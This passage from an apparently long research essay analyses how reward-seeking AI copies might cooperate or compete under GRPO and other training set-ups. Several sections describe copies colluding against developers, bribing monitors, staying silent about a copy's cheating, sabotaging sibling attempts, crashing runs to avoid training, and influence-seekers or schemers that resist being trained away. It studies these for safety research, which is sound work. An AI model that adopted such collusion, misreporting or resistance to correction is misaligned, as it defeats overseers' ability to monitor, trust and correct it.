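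Redwood Research thinks this method favours action-level seekers over own-episode seekers, though it might produce a mixture of other motives instead. Once a company had such a model, it could set the approval score to zero for real work. Every return would then equal the final score, and the model would be as useful as an own-episode seeker. It might also be safer, because a single action offers very little opportunity to seize control. Ordinary training could also accidentally give neighbouring actions slightly different incentives, because some algorithms clip, or cap, each action's advantage separately. An action-level goal is less plausible if each action is a single token, since a model can do little computation for each one, but much of the reasoning could carry over from one token to the next.

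### Whether selfish copies can cooperate

Own-episode copies may still join forces against their developers, because selfish agents often trade with each other. In the running example, B's help lowers its own score by 0.4 and raises A's from 0.2 to 0.9. Suppose A can return the favour later, lowering its own score by 0.3 and raising B's by 0.6. After both favours, B ends up with 1.2 instead of 1.0 and A with 0.6 instead of 0.2, so both do better than if B had kept to its own work.

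But B has to help first. Once it has, A can keep its 0.9 or repay B and drop to 0.6. If A cares only about its own score, it keeps the 0.9. B can foresee this, so it finishes its own subtask instead, and the copies miss a trade that both would have welcomed.

Decision theorists know this problem as Parfit's hitchhiker. The AI Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* describes a selfish traveller who is dying of thirst in the desert when an equally selfish driver stops. The driver is expert at reading faces and will take the traveller to town only if the traveller will pay on arrival. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it causes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. A traveller who follows it would not pay after reaching town, because paying could no longer cause the rescue. The driver sees this in the traveller's face and drives away.

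Redwood Research expects reinforcement learning, at least in theory, to favour agents that do not repay help. When an agent chooses each day between taking and giving, REINFORCE strengthens whatever raises that day's score, and gives no credit for a disposition that would have attracted help the day before.

Redwood Research nevertheless puts little trust in this obstacle, because returning a favour can require an extremely small sacrifice. If A gives B's score a weight w, it returns the favour in the example only if 0.6w exceeds 0.3, so w must be above 0.5. But suppose the copies have worked together to gain control of the scoring system, and A can raise B's score by one point by giving up 0.001 of its own. A will then do so if w is above 0.001. Even slight regard for other copies is enough, and so is a vague sense that one ought to honour a good bargain. Because B knows this, it has reason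 to help in the first place.

Copies can also free-ride on joint efforts. Suppose ten copies can contribute to a shared project. Each contribution adds 0.05 to every copy's score but subtracts 0.1 from the contributor's, perhaps because the contributor might get caught. If all ten contribute, each gains 0.5 and loses 0.1, for a net gain of 0.4. But if each copy takes the others' choices as given, it loses 0.05 by contributing, so none of them contributes.

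Whoever controls the rewards at the end could solve this by giving a bonus to the copies that contributed. With perfect records, any bonus above 0.05 would be enough. Redwood Research notes that the judgement of who contributed might be badly flawed, so some free-riding would remain. Suppose the judgement is right 80% of the time. A copy that contributed then gets the bonus with probability 0.8, and one that didn't gets it with probability 0.2, so contributing raises the chance of a bonus by 0.6. The bonus must therefore exceed 0.05 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.083. Poor records increase the bonus needed for cooperation, but they would prevent cooperation only if they were close to useless or the available bonus were very small.

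Repeated interaction can also help selfish agents cooperate. In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), a learner plays the game repeatedly against itself. With suitably optimistic starting estimates, it goes from always defecting to a cooperative strategy called Pavlov, which keeps a move that worked and changes one that did not. It learns this strategy faster when the reward for cooperating is higher. The learner values future rounds, though at a discount. For copies that each want their own episode's reward, the result therefore applies only if their episodes last long enough for several exchanges. Copies that meet only once would need another reason to cooperate, such as the expectation that two instances with the same weights will make the same choice.

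The copies might also rely on a third party. Redwood Research imagines an unusually ambitious instance that promises reward to many selfish ones in exchange for help. The promise would be believable if the ambitious instance looked able to take control, because it would then give up almost nothing by keeping the promise. The same offer could persuade a monitor not to report the ambitious copy, even if the monitor would otherwise have done so for its own gain. Redwood Research therefore concludes that selfishness would not reliably stop sufficiently capable models from working together, though this rests on reasoning about incentives and not on experiments with reward-seeking models.

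Because the monitor cares about its own episode's reward, one precaution is to keep no record of its run, so that nobody can go back and reward that run later. Redwood Research suggests that this might remove the simplest form of bribe with little downside, since developers who want to correct a monitor's mistake can run it again on the same case. It is unclear how much a monitor would care about more elaborate rewards, such as a future reconstruction of its run.

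## Copies that want reward wherever it occurs

On the type reading, a copy doesn't need an incentive or a favor in return to help another. In the earlier example of ten copies with a shared project, contributing raises all ten scores by 0.05 but lowers the contributor's own score by 0.1. That adds 0.4 to the total whatever the others do, so a copy that wants reward for all ten contributes without the bonus that a copy wanting only its own reward would need.

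### One utility function for every copy

The sum of r(e) over the scope S, unlike r(eᵢ), is the same whichever copy computes it. Copies with the same scope therefore share one utility function.

A copy's own score is then only one term in the sum. The copy takes an action that lowers its own score whenever the other scores in the scope gain more in total than it loses. It would let its own score fall from 1.0 to 0 if that raised the scores of a thousand other copies by 0.002 each, because together they would gain 2.0.

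In Redwood Research's terms, all the instances in the scope are terminal allies, which makes them less reliable as monitors. In the earlier example where B inspects A's repair, an own-episode seeker exposes any cheating. On the type reading, the two scores total 1.0 whether B exposes the cheating or lets it pass, so B's choice depends on any effect on other episodes. Suppose a report, like a confession, would lead the developers to fix a flaw that is worth an extra 0.3 in each of 100 later episodes. Reporting would then lose 30 points, so B stays silent. If no later episodes are affected, the common aim favours honest work in this example, because an honest repair and a correct verdict total 1.7, compared with 1.0 when A cheats.

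### How copies with one aim can still fail

Copies with the same goal may still have different information. Suppose four copies must choose between plans X and Y. All four know two advantages of X, and each also knows one advantage of Y that the others don't. Each copy knows of two advantages of X and only one of Y, so all four vote for X, although together they know of four advantages of Y.

Psychologists call this a hidden profile. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) found that groups of language models consistently failed at such problems, and built 65 tasks to study the failures. According to *Consilience* (2026), adding agents or rounds of discussion does not guarantee better reasoning, and human groups also talk much more about what everyone knows than about what only one member knows.

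Copies with the same information may still fail to settle on the best plan. Suppose copies A and B are each writing half of a program at the same time, and each must choose between a new data format and an old one. The table gives the total reward from twenty later subtasks. If the formats differ, the halves don't work together and every subtask fails.

| | B uses the new format | B uses the old format |
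|---|---|---|
| A uses the new format | 10 | 0 |
| A uses the old format | 0 | 6 |

Both copies want the total of 10. But if either uses the old format, the other does best to use it too, so they can end up with 6. If A thinks B will choose the new format with probability p, A expects a total of 10p from the new format and 6(1 − p) from the old one, so it chooses the new format only if p is above 0.375.

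The numbers come from Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), where two agents, Whiff and Poof, each decide whether to push a button. Regan uses the case against act-utilitarianism, the view that each person should do whatever has the best consequences in the circumstances, because two people can both follow that rule perfectly and still get 6. J. L. Mackie had argued that rational agents on the same side would act as if they had agreed on the best plan. Regan replies that this may be common sense, but it doesn't follow from the act-utilitarian rule. In Regan's own theory, each agent first identifies who else is willing and able to cooperate, then does its part in the best plan for that group. Hayward's *Doing Our "Best"?* likewise argues that utilitarians need "team-reasons" as well as individual ones.

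Copies have an advantage here. If A is sure that B will reason exactly as it does, A can rule out the outcomes in which they choose differently. That leaves the outcomes worth 10 and 6, so A does better by making the choice that leads to 10.

The same similarity is a handicap when the best plan requires different actions. In another of Regan's examples, the total is 4 if exactly one agent pushes, 3 if both do and 0 if neither does. Suppose nothing distinguishes the two copies, so each independently pushes with the same probability p. Their expected total is

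3p² + 4 × 2p(1 − p) = 8p − 5p²

This peaks at 3.2, when p = 0.8, so they cannot reliably get the 4. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes two identical self-driving taxis that earn 2 if they serve different groups of passengers and 1 if they go to the same group. If both taxis must follow the same strategy, the best they can do is toss coins, which earns 1.5 on average. Reprogramming only one of them doesn't help, since its partner will still be tossing a coin. The paper proves more generally that if a team's shared strategy can't be improved by small changes that every member makes together, no member can improve the outcome by changing alone.

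Experiments with language models show both effects. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of thirteen models play single-round games without communicating, and told each copy that its partner ran on the same model. They scored the results from −1 for the worst joint outcome to +1 for the best, with 0 for a standard game-theoretic baseline. Several open-weight models scored above 0 when the copies had to match but below −0.5 when they had to differ. The two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better than these models when the copies had to differ. The researchers told each player to maximise its own reward, but in these particular games the players gain or lose together, so the results are still relevant to copies with a common aim.

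Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, gave two copies ten steps to collect eight balls. A copy got a ball only if the other didn't pick the same one in the same step. Without random sampling, the copies never finished, because they kept picking the same ball and then revising their choices in the same way. Naming one "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, since the names didn't assign anyone a ball. Random sampling separated the copies on some steps, but it made them less successful at tasks where both had to pick the same ball. Their success rate rose to 99.6% when each copy derived a division of labour from the scene and then took the part that matched its role, compared with 71.1% when the copies tried to predict each other's moves.

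When two copies repeatedly grab the same ball, their collisions are poor evidence that their interests conflict, unless the copies could have avoided them.

### Whose reward counts towards the total

To judge how a type-reading model will treat its copies and other AIs, we have to specify which reward it wants. Suppose a data centre can spend a day running copies of model M, which would earn 800 points, or another company's model N, which would earn 900. It could also run a short script that writes 1 into a million reward registers, the memory locations that hold scores, without any AI doing a task.

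| Scope of the desire | Run M | Run N | Run the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for any instance of M's weights | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for any AI | 800 | 900 | 0 |
| Any high number in a reward register | 800 | 900 | 1,000,000 |

M's copies agree with each other in every row, but what they want differs between rows. With the narrowest scope, they want the machines for themselves. If N's copies have the same kind of desire for N's weights, the two models compete for them. If both models want reward for any AI, the conflict disappears, and M's copies would give up their machines to N. A developer who uses M to monitor N would want to know which scope M has, since a monitor that values N's reward has a reason to protect it.

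Copies that want reward wherever it occurs value themselves only as a means of filling registers, so they would all favour shutting themselves down to make room for the script. Kokotajlo describes one way a model might acquire a similar desire. Training on thousands of computer games could teach it to want score counters to go up wherever they exist, so a counter added to its workplace chat program would distract it from its work.

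"These weights" is also imprecise. Every update replaces θ with θ + Δθ, so if the phrase is interpreted strictly, the scope ends at the next update, and a copy in one training batch doesn't care about reward in the next. If the scope includes updated versions, it is still unclear whether it includes a version fine-tuned for one customer or a successor trained from scratch. Meinke sees an experiment in which a model sabotaged research on reward hacking as mild evidence for a scope that includes future instances.

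Widening the scope to all AIs removes the conflict of interest but may make coordination harder. In a game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), players can use a light to signal whether an animal is a cat or a dog, or remove a wall for a safe reward of 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently uses "light on" to mean "cat". This works with its own copies but often fails with other models, which have no reason to adopt the same code. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) discusses a game in which two players must choose the same lever. Several identical levers give a reward of 1.0, and a single distinctive one gives 0.9. Copies with the same arbitrary habit could get 1.0, but strangers do best to choose the distinctive lever for 0.9.

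Training may also leave the scope undefined in unfamiliar situations. Redwood Research doubts that the concept of reward applies well to many of them, such as one in which an AI fully controls the scoring process. Kokotajlo compares the problem to a philosophy class, where friends who profess the same values disagree about strange thought experiments, and the same student might answer differently if the question were framed another way. Copies with identical weights might likewise apply "reward" to new situations in different ways after reading different things. They would then no longer share a utility function.

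### Sum or average

An instance that can start other instances can change the number of episodes, so the sum and the average may rank outcomes differently. For example, ten episodes that score 0.6 each have a higher sum but a lower average than five that score 0.9 each.

| | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ten episodes at 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| Five episodes at 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.9 |

A new episode raises the sum of rewards across episodes if it scores above zero, but it raises the average only if it scores above the existing average. A model that wants the highest sum therefore has a reason to create as many easy episodes as it can, while one that wants the highest average has a reason to prevent difficult ones. For example, if four episodes would score 0.9 each and a fifth would score 0.4, cancelling the fifth raises the average from 0.8 to 0.9, although the sum falls from 4.0 to 3.6.

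The sum also depends on where the scale's zero is. If the grader subtracted 1 from every score, the ten episodes would total −4.0 and the five would total −0.5, so a model that wanted the highest sum would now prefer five. Five episodes have the higher average on both scales. But subtracting 1 doesn't affect training if the baseline also falls by 1, so we can't tell from the updates which zero a model will use when it adds up rewards.

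### Agent-relative and agent-neutral aims

Philosophers draw a related distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Derek Parfit calls a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone common aims, and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. Thomas Nagel, more formally, calls a reason agent-relative if its general statement must refer back to the person who has it, and agent-neutral otherwise. Egoism is agent-relative because each person's aim is to promote their own welfare, while utilitarianism is agent-neutral because everyone's aim is to promote welfare, no matter whose it is.

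Copies that want reward wherever it occurs have a common aim, whereas copies on the own-episode reading have identical desires that direct them to different scores. Egoism similarly applies one principle to everybody without giving them a common aim. Copies with a common aim may still have different things to do because, as Parfit points out, people who share an aim can be in different causal situations. If only B can fix the problem that is holding A up, only B has a reason to fix it, even though both want it fixed.

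A desire for "reward on the weights I run on" falls between these cases. It refers back to the agent, so by Nagel's test it is agent-relative, like a desire for the welfare of one's own family. But two sisters who each want their own family to prosper share an aim, because they belong to the same family. Copies of M likewise share an aim because they run on the same weights. M and N can be rivals because "the weights I run on" refers to different weights for each.

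One might object that an agent-neutral desire for reward isn't a desire for "my" reward. If B wants reward no matter who gets it, the word "my" adds nothing, and B would rank outcomes the same way if it discovered that it was A. B would be better described as an altruist with the unusual view that reward is what is good for others.

An instance B that wants its copy A to get reward may still be self-interested, because B may have a broad idea of itself. A person who works today to be paid next week is not being altruistic towards their future self. Similarly, if B thinks of itself as the model, running in many places at once, A's reward is B's reward too. This explanation works well if B wants reward for every instance with the same weights. It is a stretch if B wants reward for every AI, since B would have to regard its competitors as itself. It fails if B wants high numbers that a script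 writes into registers, because those are nobody's reward.

A desire for reward could also change more easily if it depends on an idea of the self. Suppose someone convinced B that it was only this one conversation. If B wanted "my reward" in the broad sense, it would become an own-episode seeker, though it would still describe its goal in the same words. If B wanted reward to occur on these weights, it would still help A despite its new belief about what it was.

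## Copies that want the update to the shared weights

On the update reading, a copy cares about a score only for its effect on the weights. It might want training to reinforce the particular actions it took. Or it might want the pattern that guides its actions to gain influence over the model's later behavior, regardless of which copy's score causes this.

Suppose B and a hundred other copies in the same batch all check what the grader rewards before starting work. B scores badly and the others score well. The update makes B's actions less likely but makes the habit of checking more common. B gets what it wanted if it wanted the habit to spread, but not if it wanted its own actions reinforced.

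For a copy that wants its own actions reinforced, the simplest utility function is its advantage, because the advantage multiplies the gradient for those actions:

Uᵢ = Aᵢ

For a copy that wants its pattern to spread, utility is the change in the pattern's strength, s(θ + Δθ) − s(θ). When the update is small, this comes to approximately

Uᵢ ≈ α × (1/N) × Σ Aⱼ × mⱼ

The sum covers all N copies in the batch. The number mⱼ measures how much reinforcing copy j's actions strengthens the pattern (formally, the dot product of the gradient of s and the gradient of log π(yⱼ | xⱼ)). It is high if the pattern produced those actions, about zero if the pattern played no part in them, and negative if they came from a competing habit. All copies that want the same pattern to spread share this sum as their utility function, so they are aligned. Copies that want their own actions reinforced each care about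 a different advantage.

### Influence-seekers

Redwood Research's influence-seeker wants its cognitive pattern to spread, so it chooses actions according to how much they increase its own influence. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a cognitive pattern as a computation inside the model that influences the model's actions. A pattern has a lot of influence if it makes a large difference to the probabilities of actions in many contexts.

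A model's influence depends on more than its training scores, since developers also test their models, retrain those that misbehave and decide which to release. Redwood Research describes a "deployment influence-seeker", which wants to be the one doing the work once the company deploys the model. If developers credibly offered high reward for harmful behaviour, a reward-seeker would accept, but a deployment influence-seeker would refuse because accepting would lead the developers to train it away.

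This gives copies a reason to protect each other. Suppose B monitors A, and the same pattern guides both of them and 30% of the model's work overall. If B reports A's cheating, B's good score will raise that share to 31%, but there is a 10% chance that the developers will withdraw the model, which would reduce the share to zero. Reporting therefore leaves an expected share of 27.9%, which is less than 30%, so B stays silent. An own-episode seeker would report A for the score.

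Redwood Research calls deployment influence-seekers "still fairly selfish overall", because they seek influence for the current cognitive pattern. They are selfish on behalf of the pattern rather than the instance, so their concern extends to every copy that the pattern guides, but not necessarily to every copy with the same weights. If a habit of gaming tests guides copy A and a habit of candour guides copy B, an update that strengthens one habit may weaken the other. A and B can then be rivals, even though both seek influence and have identical weights.

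The selfishness may also have a time limit. Redwood Research expects influence-seekers to care about the period over which selection acts on them, which might be a single training step or a whole deployment, but usually not decades. In the monitoring example, a copy that cared only about the next update would report A, because the developers wouldn't withdraw the model until after that update.

### Finish or help, measured by the update

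In the running example, B can either finish its own subtask, in which case B scores 1.0 and A scores 0.2, or help A, in which case B scores 0.6 and A scores 0.9. Suppose the algorithm uses fixed baselines of 0.8 for B's subtask and 0.5 for A's.

| B's choice | B's advantage | A's advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish its own subtask | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Help A | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

If B wants its own actions reinforced, it finishes its subtask, because +0.2 is better than −0.2. If B wants the shared pattern to spread and counts both copies equally, it helps A, because +0.2 is better than −0.1. These are the same choices as on the own-episode and type readings, because a fixed baseline subtracts the same amount from both options and so can't change which is better.

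The baseline does matter if B can keep its run out of training. Suppose the best score B can still get is 0.6. A reward-seeker would accept the 0.6 rather than get nothing. A copy that wants its own actions reinforced would rather crash the run so that the training program discards it, because an advantage of 0 is better than −0.2.

The argument for helping has a catch, which is visible in the update itself:

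Δθ = α × ½ × [−0.2 × (gradient for B's actions) + 0.4 × (gradient for A's actions)]

The algorithm credits A's gain to A's actions, such as the code that A wrote after B fixed the problem. B's decision to help gets −0.2, so the model becomes less likely to help next time.

The tendency to help shrinks whatever B does, so a pattern that consists only of helping gets weaker. Suppose a single weight sets the chance that B helps, which is now 0.5. As in the earlier example with responses A and B, the gradient is +0.5 for helping, which the weight favours, and −0.5 for finishing. The change in the weight is proportional to −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1 if B helps, and to 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.1 if B finishes.

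A broader pattern can still gain if it also guides A's work. Suppose it fully guides B whichever option B picks, and guides A to a degree m. Helping is then worth −0.2 + 0.4m to the pattern and finishing is worth 0.2 − 0.3m, so helping is better if m is above about 0.57. An influence-seeking B would therefore need to know what is driving A's behaviour, which it can't tell just from A running on the same weights.

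Joint scoring would remove this problem. If A and B both received the total score, with a baseline of 1.3, helping would give +0.2 to the actions of both copies, including the act of helping, while finishing would give both −0.1.

### Scoring attempts against each other

Many developers now compute the baseline from other attempts at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the best-known method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), to avoid the cost of training a separate value function, which is typically about as large as the model. For each question, the model makes a group of attempts, 64 in that project. The algorithm then compares each score with the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are:

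Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a model that attempts a maths question four times and scores 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and the population standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct attempts get +1 and the wrong ones get −1.

Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, omits the division. Another variant, MaxRL, divides by the group's average score, according to *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026). The table shows the advantages for four attempts that each score 0 or 1.

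| Successes | GRPO: success | GRPO: failure | Dr. GRPO: success | MaxRL: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| Two | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Three | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Four | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

A successful copy gets a reward of 1 in every row, so an own-episode seeker doesn't care how its siblings, the other attempts in its group, perform. A copy that wants its own actions reinforced wants them all to fail, because its advantage is 1.73 if it alone succeeds and 0 if everyone does. A failed copy also does better when fewer siblings succeed, getting −0.58 if one does and −1.73 if all three do. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so one copy can gain only if others lose, which makes copies with this desire rivals. MaxRL is a partial exception, because a failed attempt gets −1 whether one, two or three of its siblings succeed.

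How much a copy can gain from a success depends on how the rest of its group scores. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that a lone success among 16 attempts has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for a success in a group where half the attempts succeed. When all the attempts get the same score, none has an advantage, so the copies have nothing to compete for. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimate from the solve rates of 215,608 maths problems that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups.

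For copies that want a pattern to spread, what matters is how the pattern is distributed within the group. If it is equally present in every attempt, every mⱼ has the same value m, and the pattern's gain is proportional to

Σ Aⱼ × m = m × Σ Aⱼ = 0

Bay and Yearick's own formula leads to the same conclusion. They show that when scores are 0 or 1, GRPO's update equals the standard deviation of the scores times the difference between the average gradient of the successful attempts and that of the failed ones. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of attempts have in common.

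In a group with two successes and two failures, a pattern that appears only in both successes gets 1 + 1 = 2. If it also appears in one failure, it gets 1, and if it appears in all four attempts, it gets 0. A pattern that already guides every attempt equally therefore gains nothing, whatever the scores are, and copies that care only about its growth in this update are indifferent to how the group does. A pattern that guides only some of the attempts gains when those succeed and the others fail. This is a first-order approximation, accurate when the update is small enough that the gradients barely change along the way.

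An experiment by Soubki and colleagues shows a pattern spreading in this way. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic problems that came with a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time, five of the nine training runs produced a model that followed almost every hint, even wrong ones. When the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect on the trained models. Following hints was never rewarded directly, but it could spread if attempts that followed a hint tended to earn more reward than attempts that didn't.

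Group-relative scoring also changes how much reinforcement B's help produces. Suppose four copies attempt A's subtask, and B's help reaches only one of them. That copy scores 0.9 and the others 0.2, so the average is 0.375 and the helped copy is 0.525 above it. If B's help reaches all four, they all score 0.9, which is far more reward in total, but none scores above the average, so none is reinforced.

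### Whether siblings can hurt each other

Sibling attempts usually cannot affect one another. In *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026), for example, each attempt gets its own folder with a fresh copy of the workbook. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that creates about 3 million sandboxes (isolated computing environments) a day, so that each attempt can run in its own. But one machine may host up to 3,200 of the lighter sandboxes, and Huang and colleagues warn that agents may corrupt file systems or exhaust resources in ways that disrupt other attempts.

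Redwood Research points out that if one attempt found a way to sabotage its siblings' rewards, GRPO would select for the sabotage. If three of four attempts are about to succeed and one of them makes the other two fail, its reward is still 1, but its advantage rises from 0.58 to 1.73. Such training might produce what Redwood Research calls a zero-sum reward-seeker, which wants its reward to be high relative to the rewards that other attempts at the same task get or would have got. If the algorithm used a value function instead of a group average, the reward-seeker might also compete with attempts at similar tasks, because their scores help set the baseline.

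Redwood Research thinks zero-sum reward-seekers might be less likely to collude. However, they compete only with attempts that affect the comparison. If B monitors A, B competes with the other attempts at judging the same case, so it has no more reason than an own-episode seeker to want A to fail.

Siblings can also affect each other through the grader. Some developers want varied answers, so they give a response a higher score if it differs from the others in its group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that the expected update then follows the gradient of

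own reward + a × (total reward of the siblings)

where the weight a depends on the algorithm and K is the number of attempts in the group.

| Algorithm | Weight a | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1/(K − 1) | Beating the siblings |
| A baseline that ignores the group | 0 | A high score for oneself |
| Team-GRPO | +1 | A high total for the group |

Gao and colleagues' method, Team-GRPO, credits each response with the difference it makes to the group's average reward. With two attempts, GRPO's weight is −1, so the bonus for variety cancels out. Two different answers of equal quality both get an advantage of zero, as they would if the model had given the same answer twice.

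Gao and colleagues tested this by training a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of answers that people in various countries gave to survey questions. With two attempts per question, GRPO drove the model towards the majority answer, and the model's error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A baseline that ignored the group lowered the error to 0.13, and Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. Larger groups helped GRPO, but its error was still 0.18 with eight attempts. The experiment measured which answers each algorithm strengthens, not whether a model trained with GRPO would want to beat its siblings.

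When each score depends only on the response itself, as in most maths and coding tasks, subtracting the group's average doesn't change the expected direction of the update. In that case, GRPO puts copies that already want their own actions reinforced in competition with each other, but it doesn't train a model to compete with its copies.

### When more reward stops bringing more reinforcement

Developers often use one batch of attempts for several updates, and clipping limits how far those updates can change an action's probability. If an action has a positive advantage, the algorithm stops reinforcing it once its probability has risen by a set proportion, typically 20% according to *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026). An action that starts with a probability of 0.50 gets no further reinforcement from that batch once it reaches 0.60. If the advantage is negative,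 the algorithm stops discouraging the action after a similar fall.

Suppose each update multiplies an action's probability by 1 + 0.05A, where A is the action's advantage, and the algorithm updates up to four times on each batch.

| Advantage | Updates before clipping stops the push | Total change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four | +22% |
| 2 | Two | +21% |
| 4 | One | +20% |

A copy that wants its own actions reinforced therefore has no reason to prefer an advantage of 4 to one of 1. Suppose the baseline is fixed and the copy can choose between a safe action with an advantage of 1 and a gamble with equal chances of 4 and −1. A reward-seeker takes the gamble because its average advantage is higher, at 1.5. A copy that wants its actions reinforced prefers the safe action, which becomes 22% more probable. An advantage of −1 lowers an action's probability by about 19%, so the gamble's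 average effect on probability is less than +1%.

Redwood Research suggests that clipping might therefore favour influence-seekers over models that seek a high return. Redwood considers it equally plausible that the model would still value return but care little about increases beyond a certain point. Such a model would also choose the safe action, so its choice would not distinguish it from an influence-seeker.

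Clipping can have this effect only if the algorithm updates more than once per batch. Before the first update, no probability has changed, so nothing is clipped and an advantage of 4 produces a gradient four times as large as an advantage of 1 would. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch.

Clipping may also strengthen habits that have nothing to do with reward. A 20% limit lets an action with a probability of 0.50 gain 0.10, but lets one with a probability of 0.01 gain only 0.002. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the theory that this favours whatever the model already tends to do. The theory is one explanation for a result that *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews, in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a maths benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. If the theory is right, the random updates strengthened the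 model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.

Other researchers doubt that clipping is strong enough to do this. Some suspect that the model had already seen the benchmark, because it could complete more than half of the problems when given only the first 60% of each. If the clipping theory is right, a well-established pattern could gain influence without earning higher scores, and DAPO's higher limit on increases would give rare actions more room to grow. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (2026) describes this higher limit as a way to encourage exploration.

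### Copies as relatives

Biologists have studied a similar problem in animals that help their relatives at a cost to their own reproduction. Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, says that a gene for helping spreads if

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and r is their relatedness, which is ½ for full siblings. The gene can spread even though the helper has fewer offspring, because the relative may carry the same gene and pass it on.

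In the running example, B loses 0.4 by helping and A gains 0.7, so the rule favours helping if r is above 0.57. A and B have identical weights, which suggests that r is 1 and that a tendency to help should spread easily.

But a gradient step strengthens what A did, whereas reproduction copies genes whether or not the parent acted on them. A worker bee that has no offspring can spread a gene for helping through her mother, the queen, who passes the gene on even if she never helps anyone. When A scores well without helping anyone, the algorithm has no helping behaviour to strengthen. For a gradient step, r is therefore closer to m, the degree to which the pattern guides A's actions, and it can be near zero even though the copies are identical. Soubki and colleagues note a related limit in their toy simulation, where a trait can't grow or shrink if none of the possible responses displays it.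 In a real network, reinforcing one behaviour can also affect others that depend on the same weights, so A's gain might indirectly strengthen or weaken the tendency to help.

If siblings in a GRPO group can affect each other's scores, r is negative. In a group of four it is −⅓, so an attempt that lowered its three siblings' scores by 0.3 each would gain as much as if its own score had risen by 0.3. Gao and colleagues compare this to research by Hamilton and Schaffer on spite in small populations, where an animal can benefit from harming others because its success depends on how well it does relative to them.

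Even if helping spread through training as a gene spreads through a population, that would not show that the copies were influence-seekers. As in Turner's analogy with evolution, training can spread a pattern without producing a model that wants it to spread.

Kin selection is a better guide when developers choose between whole models. Suppose a company tests two versions of a model on the running example. Copies of the first version help each other and score 1.5 in total, while copies of the second finish their own subtasks and score 1.2. If the company releases the first version, it copies all of that version's weights, and the tendency to help is copied with them. A deployment influence-seeker that expected such a choice would have a reason to help other copies, even though each training update that scored copies separately would make helping less likely.

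## Predicting which reading training will produce

A high score fits all three readings, so a developer can't work backwards from a model's results to its goal. Working forwards from the design of the training run is more promising. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris argue that a pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Some patterns also have a head start, for instance because of what the model learned from text. The paper roughly compares the result to Bayesian inference, which updates a starting probability with new evidence. A reading with a large head start can therefore end up with the most influence even if training slightly favours another.

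### Goals that training rewards equally

Mallen and Shlegeris consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. The patterns that earn high reward have more influence once the model is deployed. To predict how a goal will fare, they ask whether a competent model pursuing it would also bring about high reward. A model whose goal is to pass only the correct tests would earn less reward than it could by also passing the faulty ones and raising its score from the reward model.

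Several kinds of model would score as well as possible in training. A fitness-seeker wants reward itself or something closely tied to it, such as influence. A schemer wants something that its influence would later bring about, such as more paperclips in thirty years, and scores well to survive training. A model could also have a bundle of narrower motives that together produce high scores, perhaps one for each kind of grader. Such a model might have no single reading of "my reward". New kinds of task make such a bundle less likely, because a model without a suitable motive does worse than one that can work out what will score well. But if the developers only ever use a handful of graders, a bundle may be enough to score well.

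A model with the own-episode or update reading is a fitness-seeker. A model with the type reading is harder to classify. If the reading covers next month's episodes, the model has a schemer's reason to survive training, because it could then collect reward in those episodes or help other copies do so. But while its tasks are independent, it scores the same as models with the other two readings.

When scores are equal, the head starts matter more. Mallen and Shlegeris list several, which pull in different directions when we apply them to the scope of a model's concern:

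- Thinking about other episodes takes time and earns nothing when tasks are independent, so any pressure for speed favours the own-episode reading.
- Redwood Research suggests that the extra reasoning a schemer needs might atrophy if training never calls on it. The same could happen to a concern for other episodes.
- There is one current episode but any number of wider scopes, such as this week's episodes or all episodes on these weights. Counting the possibilities favours the type reading.
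- Simplicity could go either way. "Reward" is a shorter description than "the reward of the episode I am in", but a model with the narrower goal has less to keep track of.

### The idea of "me" that a model starts with

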